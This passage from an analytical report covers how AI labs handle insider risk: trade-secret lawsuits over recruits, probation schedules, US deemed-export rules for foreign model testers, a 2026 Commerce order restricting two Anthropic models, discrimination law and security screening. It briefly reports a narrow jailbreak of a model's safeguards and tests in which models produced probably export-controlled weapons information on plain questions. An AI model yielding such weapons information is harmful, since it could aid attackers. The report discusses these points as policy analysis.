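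Lin dismissed the case on 24 February 2026, writing, "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself" (quoted in NC Lawyers Weekly, 2026). She refused xAI's request for a six-month pause to investigate, saying it should have investigated before suing (Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026)). xAI then filed an amended complaint, which Lin dismissed "with prejudice" on 15 June, so xAI can appeal but cannot refile the same claims. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), she reasoned that asking a new hire to talk about past work does not amount to encouraging theft.

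These rulings did not clear Li. They concerned what OpenAI had done, and Lin did not need to decide whether he had stolen anything.

Asking recruits what they bring with them is safer for a lab than not asking. An employer can be liable for secrets that its staff use in their work, and a company that ignores obvious warning signs may have trouble persuading a jury that it had no reason to know.

### Apple and OpenAI

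Apple's dispute with OpenAI concerns consumer devices rather than AI models, but Apple accuses OpenAI's managers as well as its recruits. Apple's *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026), filed on 10 July, names Tang Yew Tan, OpenAI's chief hardware officer, who had spent 24 years at Apple. Apple alleges that he told candidates who still worked there to bring "actual parts" to their interviews for "show and tell". It also alleges that he and his colleagues gave new hires an internal Apple document about security procedures for departing staff before those hires had told Apple they were leaving.

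The other individual defendant, Chang Liu, left Apple for OpenAI in January 2026 after eight years as an engineer. Apple says he did not answer its request for an exit interview, kept a work laptop, and used a flaw in Apple's login system to download dozens of confidential files over several weeks. He allegedly also told a colleague, Yu-Ting Peng, which unannounced products to study before her OpenAI interview and how to copy files without alerting security. OpenAI hired Peng about four months after Liu, according to Forlini (2026), in *Stolen laptops, data breaches, secret moles, and recruiting-as-espionage*. Apple has not sued her.

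OpenAI denies wrongdoing. In August it said that Tan had instructed employees not to use other companies' confidential information (*Apple vs OpenAI* (2026)). Its lawyers say that Apple is presenting ordinary job interviews as theft.

In mid-October Judge Edward Davila ordered OpenAI to hand over interview guides, scripts and candidates' technical presentations. He let Apple read private messages between Liu and Peng and question them and Tan under oath, but refused it early access to OpenAI's research on metal finishes and batteries. On the central issue, Apple's expert concluded that Liu had used a file containing trade secrets in March 2026, which OpenAI's expert disputes (Infobae's *Un juez ordenó a OpenAI entregarle a Apple sus registros de contratación* (2026)).

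At a hearing on 14 October, Davila said he was "highly likely" to issue an injunction against OpenAI. The company then promised not to use the disputed information while the case continued, and to have specialists copy the devices of 14 employees for examination. Davila can enforce the promise, but it is not an admission. Apple's lawyer said that only "a few" of the roughly 400 former Apple employees at OpenAI were "bad apples".

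OpenAI has a similar complaint about Apple. An engineer left Apple for OpenAI in December 2025 and returned to Apple six months later. The company alleges that he sent more than 100 confidential files to personal accounts and in July described OpenAI's projects to Apple managers in Asia (Libnanews' *Industrial secrets* (2026)). Apple denies getting confidential information from him. OpenAI filed counterclaims on 27 November. Neither company has proved theft in court, and the trial is due to begin on 19 July 2027.

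If Apple proves the interview allegations, it will have evidence that the new employer asked for the secrets, which xAI lacked. A lab can do much to reduce the risk of such requests because it controls its own interviews.

### Why a large offer does not secure loyalty

Recruits who leave again usually do so openly and lawfully. Google paid more than $2 billion in a deal that brought back Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the design behind today's language models, and part of his startup's team. In June 2026 he announced he was leaving for OpenAI. Two days later John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, said he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic (Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026)).

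### Researchers who crossed between American and Chinese labs

Most of the well-known moves between American and Chinese labs have been to Chinese ones. Wu Yonghui, a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, left in February 2025 to head research at Seed, ByteDance's AI division. Alibaba reportedly hired Hao Zhou from the same lab to work on its Qwen models, and Yang Zhilin, who had worked at Meta and Google, founded Moonshot AI (CNBC's *China may move toward US path on AI as firms poach employees* (2026)). CNBC describes these as job moves in a competitive market and does not accuse any of the three of taking secrets.

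Apple accuses Chen Shi, who worked on the Apple Watch and left for the Chinese phone maker Oppo, of gathering trade secrets before he left and passing them to Oppo. According to Apple World Today's *Apple sues former employee for leaking trade secrets*, he told colleagues he was going back to China to care for his family. If he did give a false reason for leaving, that is more suspicious than his move to Oppo.

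Fewer recruits are publicly known to have joined American labs straight from a Chinese AI lab. China's travel controls probably make such moves harder, and a recruit with family in China has good reason to avoid publicity.

Yao Shunyu's case shows how politics can strain a researcher's loyalty without any misconduct. Yao, a physicist who had studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing and at Stanford, joined Anthropic in October 2024 and resigned in September 2025. In *My infant year as an AI researcher*, Yao (2025) attributes about 40 per cent of his decision to Anthropic's "anti-china statements", especially a recent announcement that called China an "adversarial nation". He thought most of his colleagues would also disagree with that description, but he saw no way to stay. He would not explain most of the other 60 per cent because it involved internal Anthropic information.

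Reports that he left because of Anthropic's position on China are therefore only partly right. He joined Google DeepMind, another American lab, ten days after resigning. (Tech Buzz China's *YAO Shunyu (Stanford physics)* (2026) notes that he is easily confused with a Tencent researcher of the same name.) He criticised Anthropic in public but kept its secrets, so a manager who had taken his objection as a sign of disloyalty would have been wrong. Still, Anthropic lost a researcher to a direct competitor partly because of how it talked about his country. A lab that recruits from a rival state should expect some recruits to dislike that state's government and still resent hearing their country described as an enemy.

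### Operation Paperclip and altered records

In Operation Paperclip, the United States recruited more than 1,600 German scientists and engineers after the Second World War, partly to keep them away from the Soviet Union. President Truman's policy, approved in September 1946, excluded anyone who had been more than a nominal member of the Nazi Party. The Joint Intelligence Objectives Agency, the military body that ran the programme, wanted some of these people anyway and got officials in Germany to rewrite the security reports on them. A September 1947 report described the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, a former SS officer, as a potential security threat. A revised version from early 1948 concluded that he might not be one. The journalist Linda Hunt used government files to expose the changes in the 1980s.

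Paperclip gave the United States the skills it wanted. Von Braun led the development of the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. At first, the army let his team leave their base at Fort Bliss, Texas, only with an escort.

The harm from the false records took longer to appear. Arthur Rudolph, who managed the Saturn V programme, had run production at an underground factory where concentration-camp prisoners built V-2 rockets. In 1945, an American interrogator recommended interning him. In 1984, after the Justice Department investigated his past, he left the country and gave up his American citizenship. For decades, officials who relied on the cleaned-up file had been assessing him on false information.

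A research director who badly wants a famous recruit has a motive to play down a bad reference. The director should be able to argue that the recruit is worth the risk, but someone else should keep the recruit's file, and nobody should be able to remove the reference from it.

The comparison with Paperclip is poor in other ways. Nazi Germany had collapsed, so it couldn't give the engineers orders or offer them their old jobs. Modern recruits' former employers or governments still exist, and may sue them, rehire them or pressure their families. Paperclip's worst moral problem, complicity in atrocities, also has no parallel in an ordinary move between AI labs.

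### Yuri Nosenko and the cost of distrust

Yuri Nosenko, a Soviet KGB officer, first gave information to the CIA in 1962 and defected in early 1964, about ten weeks after President Kennedy's assassination. He said he had seen the KGB's file on Lee Harvey Oswald, the accused assassin, who had once lived in the Soviet Union, and that the KGB had not recruited Oswald. Some CIA officers suspected that Moscow had sent Nosenko to tell them this. An earlier defector, Anatoliy Golitsyn, had warned them to expect false defectors, and Nosenko had exaggerated his rank and contradicted himself.

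In April 1964 the CIA confined Nosenko without charge. It held him for about three and a half years, much of that time in a concrete cell it had built for him in Virginia. John Hart, a CIA officer who later reviewed the case, told Congress that interrogators had questioned Nosenko on 292 of his 1,277 days in confinement. He never confessed, and a new internal inquiry accepted him as genuine in 1968. The agency later paid him compensation and employed him as a consultant.

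Nosenko's accusers could fit almost any answer into their theory, because they took knowledge as a sign that the KGB had briefed him and ignorance as a sign that he was an impostor. They did have real grounds for doubt. Tennent Bagley, one of his first CIA handlers, argued for the rest of his life that Nosenko was a plant, and a congressional committee concluded in 1979 that he had lied about Oswald. But a genuine defector can also lie, perhaps to seem more important. If a lab catches a recruit inflating his old job title, it has reason to question his honesty but very little evidence about whether he is a spy.

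A lab cannot imprison a recruit, and if it distrusts him too much, he will probably resign and join a competitor. The lab hires him for his work and can test whether his code runs, whereas the CIA wanted Nosenko's account of events in Moscow, which it had few ways to check. Good code does not prove loyalty, though. Nosenko could not safely go home because a Soviet court had sentenced him to death in his absence, while an engineer can be back at his old company within six months.

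### Probationary access for recruits

A lab's precautions should begin before it makes an offer. The recruiter can tell candidates in writing to bring no files, parts or unpublished results, and to say so if a question involves confidential information. But a written rule does little if the manager interviewing them ignores it. If OpenAI is right that Tan told staff not to use other companies' secrets, and Apple is right about his interviews, both happened in the same team. For candidates from a direct competitor, a lawyer from outside the hiring team could check the questions beforehand and attend some of the interviews.

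When he joins, the recruit signs an agreement confirming that he has returned his old employer's devices and documents and promising not to use its secrets. The lab gives him a new laptop and bars personal storage accounts from its network. If he finds old work files at home, an independent specialist can preserve a copy for the lawyers and remove the files from his devices. He should not give the files to his new manager, who would then have them too, or quietly delete them, because that could look like destroying evidence. The lab should also answer letters from the old employer. Apple says it wrote to OpenAI in February 2026 to ask what precautions OpenAI was taking and never got a reply. Patricia Dyck, a lawyer quoted by Biermann, thinks a serious answer could have avoided the lawsuit.

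A waiting period keeps the recruit away from work that overlaps with his old job while the secrets he remembers go out of date. If a lab pays someone $3 million a year and he is half as useful during a six-month wait, the wait costs the lab $750,000. A shorter wait may be enough for a recruit who mainly knew launch dates, but a training method can stay valuable for much longer.

The same months can serve as a probation. The periods in this schedule are only illustrative:

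| Time | Work | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first day | Interviews about general skills and published research | None |
| Months 1 to 3 | A project that does not overlap with the old job | Ordinary tools and that project's files |
| Months 4 to 9 | A larger role in the same project | Unpublished results that the project needs |
| From month 10 | Overlapping work, if the lawyers agree | Whatever the post requires, on the same terms as for other staff |

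The schedule for widening a recruit's access should depend on what he knows and where he worked, so that an American from a direct competitor waits as long as a Chinese engineer with similar knowledge. The lab should tell him the dates and what could delay the next step, such as an undisclosed second job. If nothing like that turns up, his access should widen on time. The lab should not extend his probation because of a vague feeling that he is "not quite one of us", or he could end up in Nosenko's position, with no way to prove himself.

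Probation works best against people who leave quickly and does much less against those who stay. Under this schedule, the engineer who returned to Apple after six months would never have reached the final stage, though he could still have copied his own project's files. Linwei Ding and Abdulrahman Alfozan would both have completed probation with clean records, because their proven or alleged misconduct came later. A lab therefore also needs to limit long-serving employees' access.

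## When may a lab treat foreign staff differently?

American export law sometimes requires a lab to keep foreign staff away from information until the government grants a licence. Outside those cases, a lab that restricts people because of their citizenship or national origin may break discrimination law. Both sets of rules depend heavily on legal status, which changes when someone receives a green card, even though their relatives, debts and contacts stay the same.

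### Foreign persons and deemed exports

Under US export law, a foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected individual, such as a refugee or someone with asylum. (Foreign companies and governments count too.) A Chinese engineer with a green card is therefore a foreign national but not a foreign person.

A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats it as an export to that person's country. The regulation, published by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, covers source code, which programmers write, but not object code, the version that a computer runs. Boston College's *Key Definitions* lists demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits as forms of release.

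A lab has to check two sets of regulations. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover "dual-use" technology, which has both civilian and military uses. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover weapons and the technical data needed to make or use them.

The EAR and the ITAR also assign people to countries differently. The EAR use the country where a person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. The ITAR count every country where the person has ever held citizenship or now has permanent residency. A Chinese citizen who became a permanent resident of Canada and now works in California on a visa normally counts as Canadian under the EAR and as Chinese under the ITAR. If a person's status is uncertain, the lab can ask Commerce officials, who look at family, professional, financial and employment ties, according to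 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports*.

### A Chinese citizen tests an unreleased model

Suppose a lab in San Francisco wants a Chinese citizen on an H-1B work visa to test an unreleased model for weapons knowledge. She would ask it how to make dangerous pathogens, record the answers and judge how much they would help an attacker.

Before she starts, the lab has to work out what information she could get from the model. An answer that repeats a textbook or a public website usually falls outside both the EAR and the ITAR. A proprietary method for producing Nipah virus or the 1918 strain of influenza may fall under the EAR, and a method for weaponising anthrax may fall under the ITAR. These examples come from *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025). The lab's own test reports can also contain controlled information, and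 the exclusions for published work don't cover them because the lab keeps them confidential.

A model trained only on public data can still produce export-controlled information, because it can combine published facts into instructions that no publication contains. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes a test by the Law Reform Institute of models from four American developers. Each model produced information, in at least one weapons category, that an ITAR specialist thought was probably controlled. The testers asked straightforward questions and did not try to get around the models' safeguards. They didn't build anything from the answers, so they don't know whether the answers were accurate.

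The lab, not the tester, applies for the licence. Under the EAR, it must apply if it intends to give a foreign person controlled technology that it would need a licence to send to her home country. It would need one to send the Nipah method to China, so it needs one to share the method with her. The application contains her passport, visa, work authorisation and résumé, a letter of explanation and the lab's plan for controlling access. Each application covers one person, and a decision can take a month or more. For the anthrax method, the lab would have to apply to the State Department, whose policy is to refuse when the recipient is a Chinese national.

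While the application is pending, the lab must keep her away from the controlled work. She can't run those prompts, read the transcripts or sit in on a briefing about them. She can keep her job and test the model's coding or mathematics, while a colleague who is a US citizen runs the weapons test and gives her a summary without the controlled details.

The wait for a licence matters because labs try to finish these evaluations within weeks. Bloomfield and colleagues say a lab can delay the model, use only American testers and lose expertise, or risk breaking the law. A licence that covers several years would help with the next model, though probably not with the current one. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for general permission to run such tests without individual licences.

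A lab should consider export licensing before a foreign worker arrives. When employers file for an H-1B worker, they must certify whether they need an export licence for the technology the worker will receive. If they do, they must promise to keep the worker from it until they have the licence. It is hard to certify accurately whether a model that does not exist yet will need a licence.

Her country and status change the result, even if the test stays the same:

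| Tester's status | Proprietary method for producing Nipah virus (EAR) | Method for weaponising anthrax (ITAR) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen on a US work visa | Commerce licence needed | State Department approval needed, normally refused |
| Chinese citizen with later Canadian permanent residency, on a US work visa | Usually no licence | State Department approval needed, normally refused |
| British citizen on a US work visa | Usually no licence | State Department approval needed |
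| Chinese citizen with a green card | No licence | No licence |

The British and Canadian cases are easier under the EAR because both countries belong to the Australia Group, whose 43 members cooperate against the spread of chemical and biological weapons.

### The same test with a green card

If the tester is a permanent resident, the lab can give her both methods without an export licence, as long as she stays in the United States. If she logs in from Shanghai or carries the results there, that is an ordinary export. Another rule forbids US persons, including permanent residents, from supporting biological weapons programmes anywhere. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that honest safety testing should not break this rule, but they want the government to confirm it.

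Abdulrahman Alfozan and Linwei Ding both held green cards, so the deemed-export rule gave neither OpenAI nor Google a reason to restrict them.

The deemed-export rule also places few limits on most of what a lab wants to protect. Technology that is subject to the EAR but not on the control list falls into a residual category, EAR99, and exporters can send most of it abroad without a licence. A January 2025 rule would have added the weights of advanced models to the list, but the Trump administration announced that May that it was rescinding the rule. Unless the government imposes a special control, a Chinese citizen on a visa can therefore usually learn a lab's ordinary training methods lawfully. The lab may have good reasons to withhold these methods from her, but the deemed-export rule doesn't usually require it to.

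### What a technology control plan contains

A technology control plan sets out in writing who may access controlled technology and how the organisation screens, limits and logs that access. Defence contractors, chip makers and universities have used such plans for decades. The Bureau of Industry and Security looks for management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation in a plan.

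The plan for the weapons test would name the people who may run the prompts and read the results. It would assign the transcripts to a separate workspace, list the places where the team may discuss them, and explain what a tester should do if a harmless question produces an answer containing controlled information. An auditor would later compare that list of people with those who opened the files.

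Just Security recommends recording employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs, because a conventional access log shows only who opened a stored file, while a model generates new information on request. If a foreign person receives controlled information by accident, the lab can then find out exactly what she saw and report it to the government, although it cannot undo the disclosure.

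The plan mainly keeps the number of licences small, since most staff never need answers about weapons, but it does not replace a licence. It can also cover more people than export law does. If a lab applies its access list and logging to everyone on the weapons team, including citizens, it would have a record of an insider like Ding as well as of colleagues on visas.

### ITAR section 126.18 and a person's contacts

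Under section 126.18 of the ITAR, nationality does not by itself bar someone from defence technology. A foreign company that already has State Department approval may share unclassified technical data with its regular employees from other countries. It needs no further approval if the host government has given those employees a security clearance, or if the company has screened them and had them sign a non-disclosure agreement.

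Companies screen for "substantive contacts" with countries such as China and Russia. These include regular travel to the country, continuing contact with its agents or nationals, business relationships, a home there, and a salary from there. If a company finds such contacts, the regulation presumes a risk of diversion unless the State Department decides otherwise.

This exemption covers employees of approved recipients abroad, such as an Indian engineer at an approved company in London, so it would not help the lab in San Francisco. An American lab can use the same questions in its own screening, as Just Security recommends, but it still needs approval to give ITAR data to a foreign person.

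The test is a better way to judge people than a passport check. It could clear a Chinese citizen whose whole family lives in Toronto and, if the lab also applied it to U.S. citizens, would flag an American consultant with a Chinese salary. But "continuing contact with nationals", read literally, could include a weekly call to one's mother in Chengdu. A screener who counts every such call will list Chinese-born employees but learn little about which of them an official has approached.

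### The June 2026 order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On Friday 12 June 2026, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. He ordered the company to obtain a licence before it exported or transferred two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any country or "to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes the letter and reports that he threatened civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by the law firm Spencer Fane.

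Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards and was open to the general public, while Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards and went to fewer customers, as Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains.

Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at such short notice, so it disabled both models for all customers. It also cut off its own employees who were foreign persons, some of whom had presumably helped build the models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the order as covering "any foreign national", but the wording of Lutnick's letter excludes permanent residents and people with asylum. The letter did cover foreign testers. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, and Anthropic would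 have needed a licence to let the institute's British staff continue.

Lutnick's stated reason was an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models (iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). Officials had heard of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. According to The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026), White House adviser David Sacks said Anthropic's chief executive had refused when the administration told him to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

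These accounts conflict, and neither gives much reason to lock out Anthropic's staff. A weakness in a public product's safeguards is a reason to worry about outside users, but it isn't evidence about employees, whom Anthropic could identify and monitor.

The order also confused the people it affected. Managers' explanations kept changing, and almost a week later many employees still did not know why the government had acted. "Does anyone know what to believe?" one of them wrote, according to New York Times reporting cited in NDTV's *"What To Believe?" US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused*.

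On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but left Fable 5 restricted. For the next four days, Anthropic's foreign staff could lawfully use Mythos 5 without a licence but still needed one for Fable 5, even though it had more safeguards.

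Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. He wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day (Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*). The withdrawal did not establish when a lab's foreign staff would need a licence for the next model.

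### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick relied on two powers. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the EAR lets the department tell a particular company that it needs a licence because an export might reach a foreign military-intelligence service. The department does this in an "is-informed" letter, which can be private. Section 744.22 concerns a limited set of countries, but Lutnick's order covered a Canadian engineer in San Francisco as well as a Chinese one. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

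A second objection is that someone who uses a model may not receive any technology, since she sees the answers to her prompts but never the weights or the source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the deemed-export rule requires a "release", and that the department said in 2016 that the mere possibility of access to technology does not count as one. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had treated remote use of software as outside export controls if the user did not receive the technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under the export rules, which suggests that some of its members thought the department lacked the power to regulate it.

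The government could reply that users can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers (distillation). This is a real risk, and Anthropic has accused Chinese labs of doing it. But engineers can also reverse-engineer object code into something like source code, and the regulation still excludes object code from deemed exports. The government would have a stronger case with employees who handle the weights, because the weights and the model's structure together are the technology.

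The Commerce Department could also have argued that particular answers from the models contain controlled technology. That argument would have fitted the weapons test well, but Lutnick's letter was about the models as a whole and identified no such answers.

On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick to ask whether his department had followed the consultation process in the 2018 act (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one.

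### Fears of a wider ban on foreign staff

The Information's *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond* reported that the June letter revived fears of the wider ban on foreign employees that officials had suggested earlier. According to The State of AI's summary of that report, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company had argued forcefully to the government for hiring the best people from anywhere. None of this amounts to a general ban. An idea officials discussed, a temporary order to one company and an industry-wide rule would affect an employee very differently.

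The threat continued after June. Kessler said at the July hearing that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not cooperate before release (S&P Global, 2026). Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could instead publish a control with technical thresholds, so that every developer knows which models it covers. A lab could then apply for licences before a launch instead of locking out its staff on a Friday evening.

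The same administration had offered, a week before the letter, to help labs vet their staff.

### When treating foreign staff differently is discrimination

The Immigration and Nationality Act forbids employers to discriminate by citizenship status when they recruit, hire or dismiss. It protects US citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents who gained that status recently. Permanent residents usually become eligible for citizenship after five years, and they lose this protection if they do not apply within six months of becoming eligible. They still do not count as foreign persons under export-control rules. An employer may discriminate by citizenship if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it.

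US export law uses the Immigration and Nationality Act's list of protected individuals, so the two rarely conflict. An employer never needs a deemed-export licence for someone the act protects. The act's ban on citizenship-status discrimination does not cover people on H-1B visas, so it allows rules about foreign persons.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by national origin in hiring and in the terms of a job, which can include access to the tools an employee needs. The Supreme Court held in 1973 that citizenship and national origin are different, but also that an employer may not use a citizenship rule as a cover for bias about origin. A lab that restricts all foreign persons from one set of files therefore has a better defence than one that restricts people with Chinese names. Title VII has a security exception, but it applies only where a government security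 programme, rather than the lab's own policy, sets a requirement for the post and the person does not meet it.

Another federal law, section 1981, guarantees equal rights to make and benefit from contracts. The federal appeals court that covers California has read it to forbid discrimination against non-citizens based on their citizenship. In 2024, in a case against Meta, the same court held that the law also protects American citizens who lose jobs to visa holders. A lab that uses citizenship as a shortcut for judging risk could face claims from either group.

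While Lutnick's order was in force, Anthropic could say that it restricted its foreign staff because the government required it. After 30 June it could no longer give that reason for these models. Another lab that shut out foreign staff merely because it expected a similar letter would have no legal order to cite.

### The Justice Department's case against SpaceX

In August 2023 the Justice Department accused SpaceX of discouraging refugees and people with asylum from applying for jobs, and of refusing to consider or hire them, between 2018 and 2022. SpaceX had said publicly that export law allowed it to hire only citizens and permanent residents. The department said that export law treats refugees and people with asylum the same as those two groups. It also said that SpaceX made more than 10,000 hires in that period, and that only one of them had identified himself in his application as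 having asylum.

SpaceX denied the allegations and argued that the administrative judge hearing the case held office unconstitutionally. In November 2023 a federal judge in Texas stopped the proceedings on that ground. The Justice Department dropped the case in February 2025, after the change of administration, so no judge ruled on whether SpaceX had discriminated.

The department's reading of the statute is still convincing, because the export definition lists the protected groups. Smaller cases ended in settlements. In 2018 the law firm Clifford Chance agreed to pay $132,000 after limiting an ITAR project to US citizens without dual citizenship. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 over asking permanent residents for extra documents to check their export status. A lab can avoid both mistakes by asking whether someone is a foreign person only for posts that involve controlled technology,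 and by keeping that question separate from the check on whether they may work in the United States.

### California's rules on background reports

Many frontier labs are headquartered in California. Under the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, an employer that pays an outside firm to report on someone's character, reputation or way of life must tell that person in writing what the inquiry covers, get their written permission and let them request a copy of the report.

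For most checks these are reasonable protections. An applicant can point out that the investigator has confused her with someone of the same name, which is a real risk with common Chinese names in English spelling. But a report on possible links to a foreign intelligence service may reveal how the investigator found them. A Just Security article reports that Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told senators that "a counterintelligence assessment is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". The article suggests that Congress override the state's procedures for a small number of sensitive AI posts.

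Lyons has a point about sources, but an applicant can't easily correct a report she isn't allowed to see. An employer could withhold an informant's name and still tell the applicant that it is worried about an undisclosed job in Shanghai, so that she can explain. The act already makes an exception for investigations of suspected misconduct, so an employer that has found a hidden recorder doesn't have to ask the suspect for permission to investigate.

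### Britain and the European Union

Neither Britain nor the EU has a general deemed-export rule like the American one. Their controls mainly apply when technology leaves their territory, though narrower rules cover help given within it that may contribute to weapons programmes elsewhere. A Chinese citizen in London can normally receive listed dual-use technology without an export licence if nobody has reason to suspect it will contribute to such a programme.

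British discrimination law is stricter about nationality. The Equality Act 2010 includes nationality in its definition of race, so a London lab that refuses a post to Chinese citizens has to justify the refusal directly. The act allows proportionate steps to safeguard national security, but a lab-wide ban on one nationality would be much harder to defend than a limit on one post.

EU law forbids employers to discriminate against citizens of other member states because of their nationality. The EU directive on race and ethnic origin does not cover nationality as such, so a Chinese citizen often depends on national law for protection. At some sensitive laboratories in France, officials must approve anyone, French or foreign, before they may work in a restricted zone.

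American rules can still apply to American technology abroad. If a lab sends controlled technology from California to its London office, it may need US permission before showing it to an employee from a third country, which American lawyers call a deemed re-export. The office must then satisfy the US government without breaking British equality law. The State Department introduced section 126.18 in 2011 partly because allied countries had complained about this kind of conflict. By allowing employers in those countries to screen staff for contacts, the section made it easier for them to obey both American and local law.

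## How are staff screened, and what does screening miss?

Personnel screening checks that people are who they claim to be and looks for reasons in their background to keep them away from sensitive work. It is fairly good at catching false identities, invented careers and undisclosed second jobs, but it has a poor record of predicting which honest recruits will steal something five years later.

Governments have screened people for secret work for decades and publish many of their standards. AI labs publish very little about theirs, so this section follows an invented applicant to show what a lab could do.

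### An applicant for a post with access to the weights

Suppose an engineer applies to a lab in San Francisco for a job running the machines that hold the model weights. She grew up in Chengdu, came to the United States for a doctorate and became an American citizen in 2019. Her retired parents still live in Chengdu, her brother works for a state-owned bank there, and she owns half of her parents' flat. Export law treats her like any other citizen, so it gives the lab no reason to restrict her.

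The lab first verifies her identity by examining her passport in person, and confirms that she may work in the United States. It then compares her name and date of birth with government lists of people under sanctions or export restrictions. A match on the name alone means little, because many people may share it. These checks are cheap, and they stop many impostors if the lab also makes sure that the person who starts work is the one it interviewed.

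Next, the lab asks her universities to confirm her degrees and calls her former employers on numbers it looks up itself, since a fraudster can supply a friend's number. It compares her CV with company registers and with the affiliations on her papers. If a paper lists a post at a Chinese university that her CV leaves out, the lab should ask her why, as she may have a good explanation.

She also fills in a form about her relatives abroad and their jobs, her travel, foreign property, debts, outside work and any application to a state talent programme. With her permission, the lab gets her credit report. The form is useful even if she lies on it, because the lab can act on a proven lie without showing that she is a spy.

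Someone other than the candidate's future manager interviews her about the form and then speaks to her referees. The interviewer might ask what she would do if an official visited her parents and asked about her job. The lab learns something from her answer, but it may gain more by telling her whom to call if this happens and promising that she will not lose her job for calling.

### Foreign influence and foreign preference

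The US government uses thirteen adjudicative guidelines to decide who may hold a security clearance. They took effect in June 2017 as Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4) and cover subjects such as debt, drug use, criminal conduct and the handling of protected information. Each guideline lists facts that raise a concern and facts that can offset it. Officials weigh these against the person's whole record and must resolve any doubt in favour of national security. Just Security suggests that labs adapt the guidelines for their most sensitive roles.

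Guideline B, on foreign influence, covers ties that could divide someone's loyalties or give another government leverage over them. Contact with a relative abroad raises a concern if it creates a "heightened risk" of pressure or exploitation, so a brother in Chengdu counts for more than one in Toronto. The engineer's flat could also raise a concern if it made up much of her wealth, as could failing to report a foreign contact when the rules required it.

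Several facts can offset such a concern:

- Her relatives' position makes it unlikely that she will have to choose between them and the United States.
- Her ties to the United States are so deep that an official can expect her to choose it.
- Her foreign contacts are casual and infrequent.
- She promptly reported any approach or threat, as the rules required.
- Her foreign property is too small to influence her.

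If the engineer calls her parents every week, she can't describe the contact as casual. Her husband and children in California would help her case, and so would her finances, since her half of the flat is worth $80,000 and her American shares are worth $2 million. She might still fail, because the administrative judges who hear contractors' cases place a very heavy burden on applicants with close family in a hostile country.

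Guideline C, on foreign preference, covers conduct that favours another country over the United States, such as taking a job with a foreign government or hiding a foreign passport. Dual citizenship does not disqualify anyone by itself, but it becomes a problem if it conflicts with American interests or the person conceals it. To offset a concern, an applicant can point out that they hold a second citizenship only through birth or parentage, or offer to give up a citizenship that causes a conflict.

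The engineer lost her Chinese citizenship when she became an American citizen, and nothing she has done suggests a preference for China, so Guideline C hardly affects her. Guideline B is still a serious obstacle. An American-born engineer with a secret post at a Chinese military university would have trouble under both guidelines.

Under SEAD 4, officials judge applicants by their ties and conduct, but they still have to guess how an applicant would react if someone threatened her parents. A lab should be cautious about copying the rule that any doubt counts against the applicant, because its rivals will hire the people it turns away.

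### The decision and the right to appeal

The lab can give the engineer full access, refuse her, or hire her on conditions, such as starting on machines that do not hold the weights and reporting trips to China in advance. Her future manager should not make this decision, for the same reason that a research director should not control a famous recruit's file.

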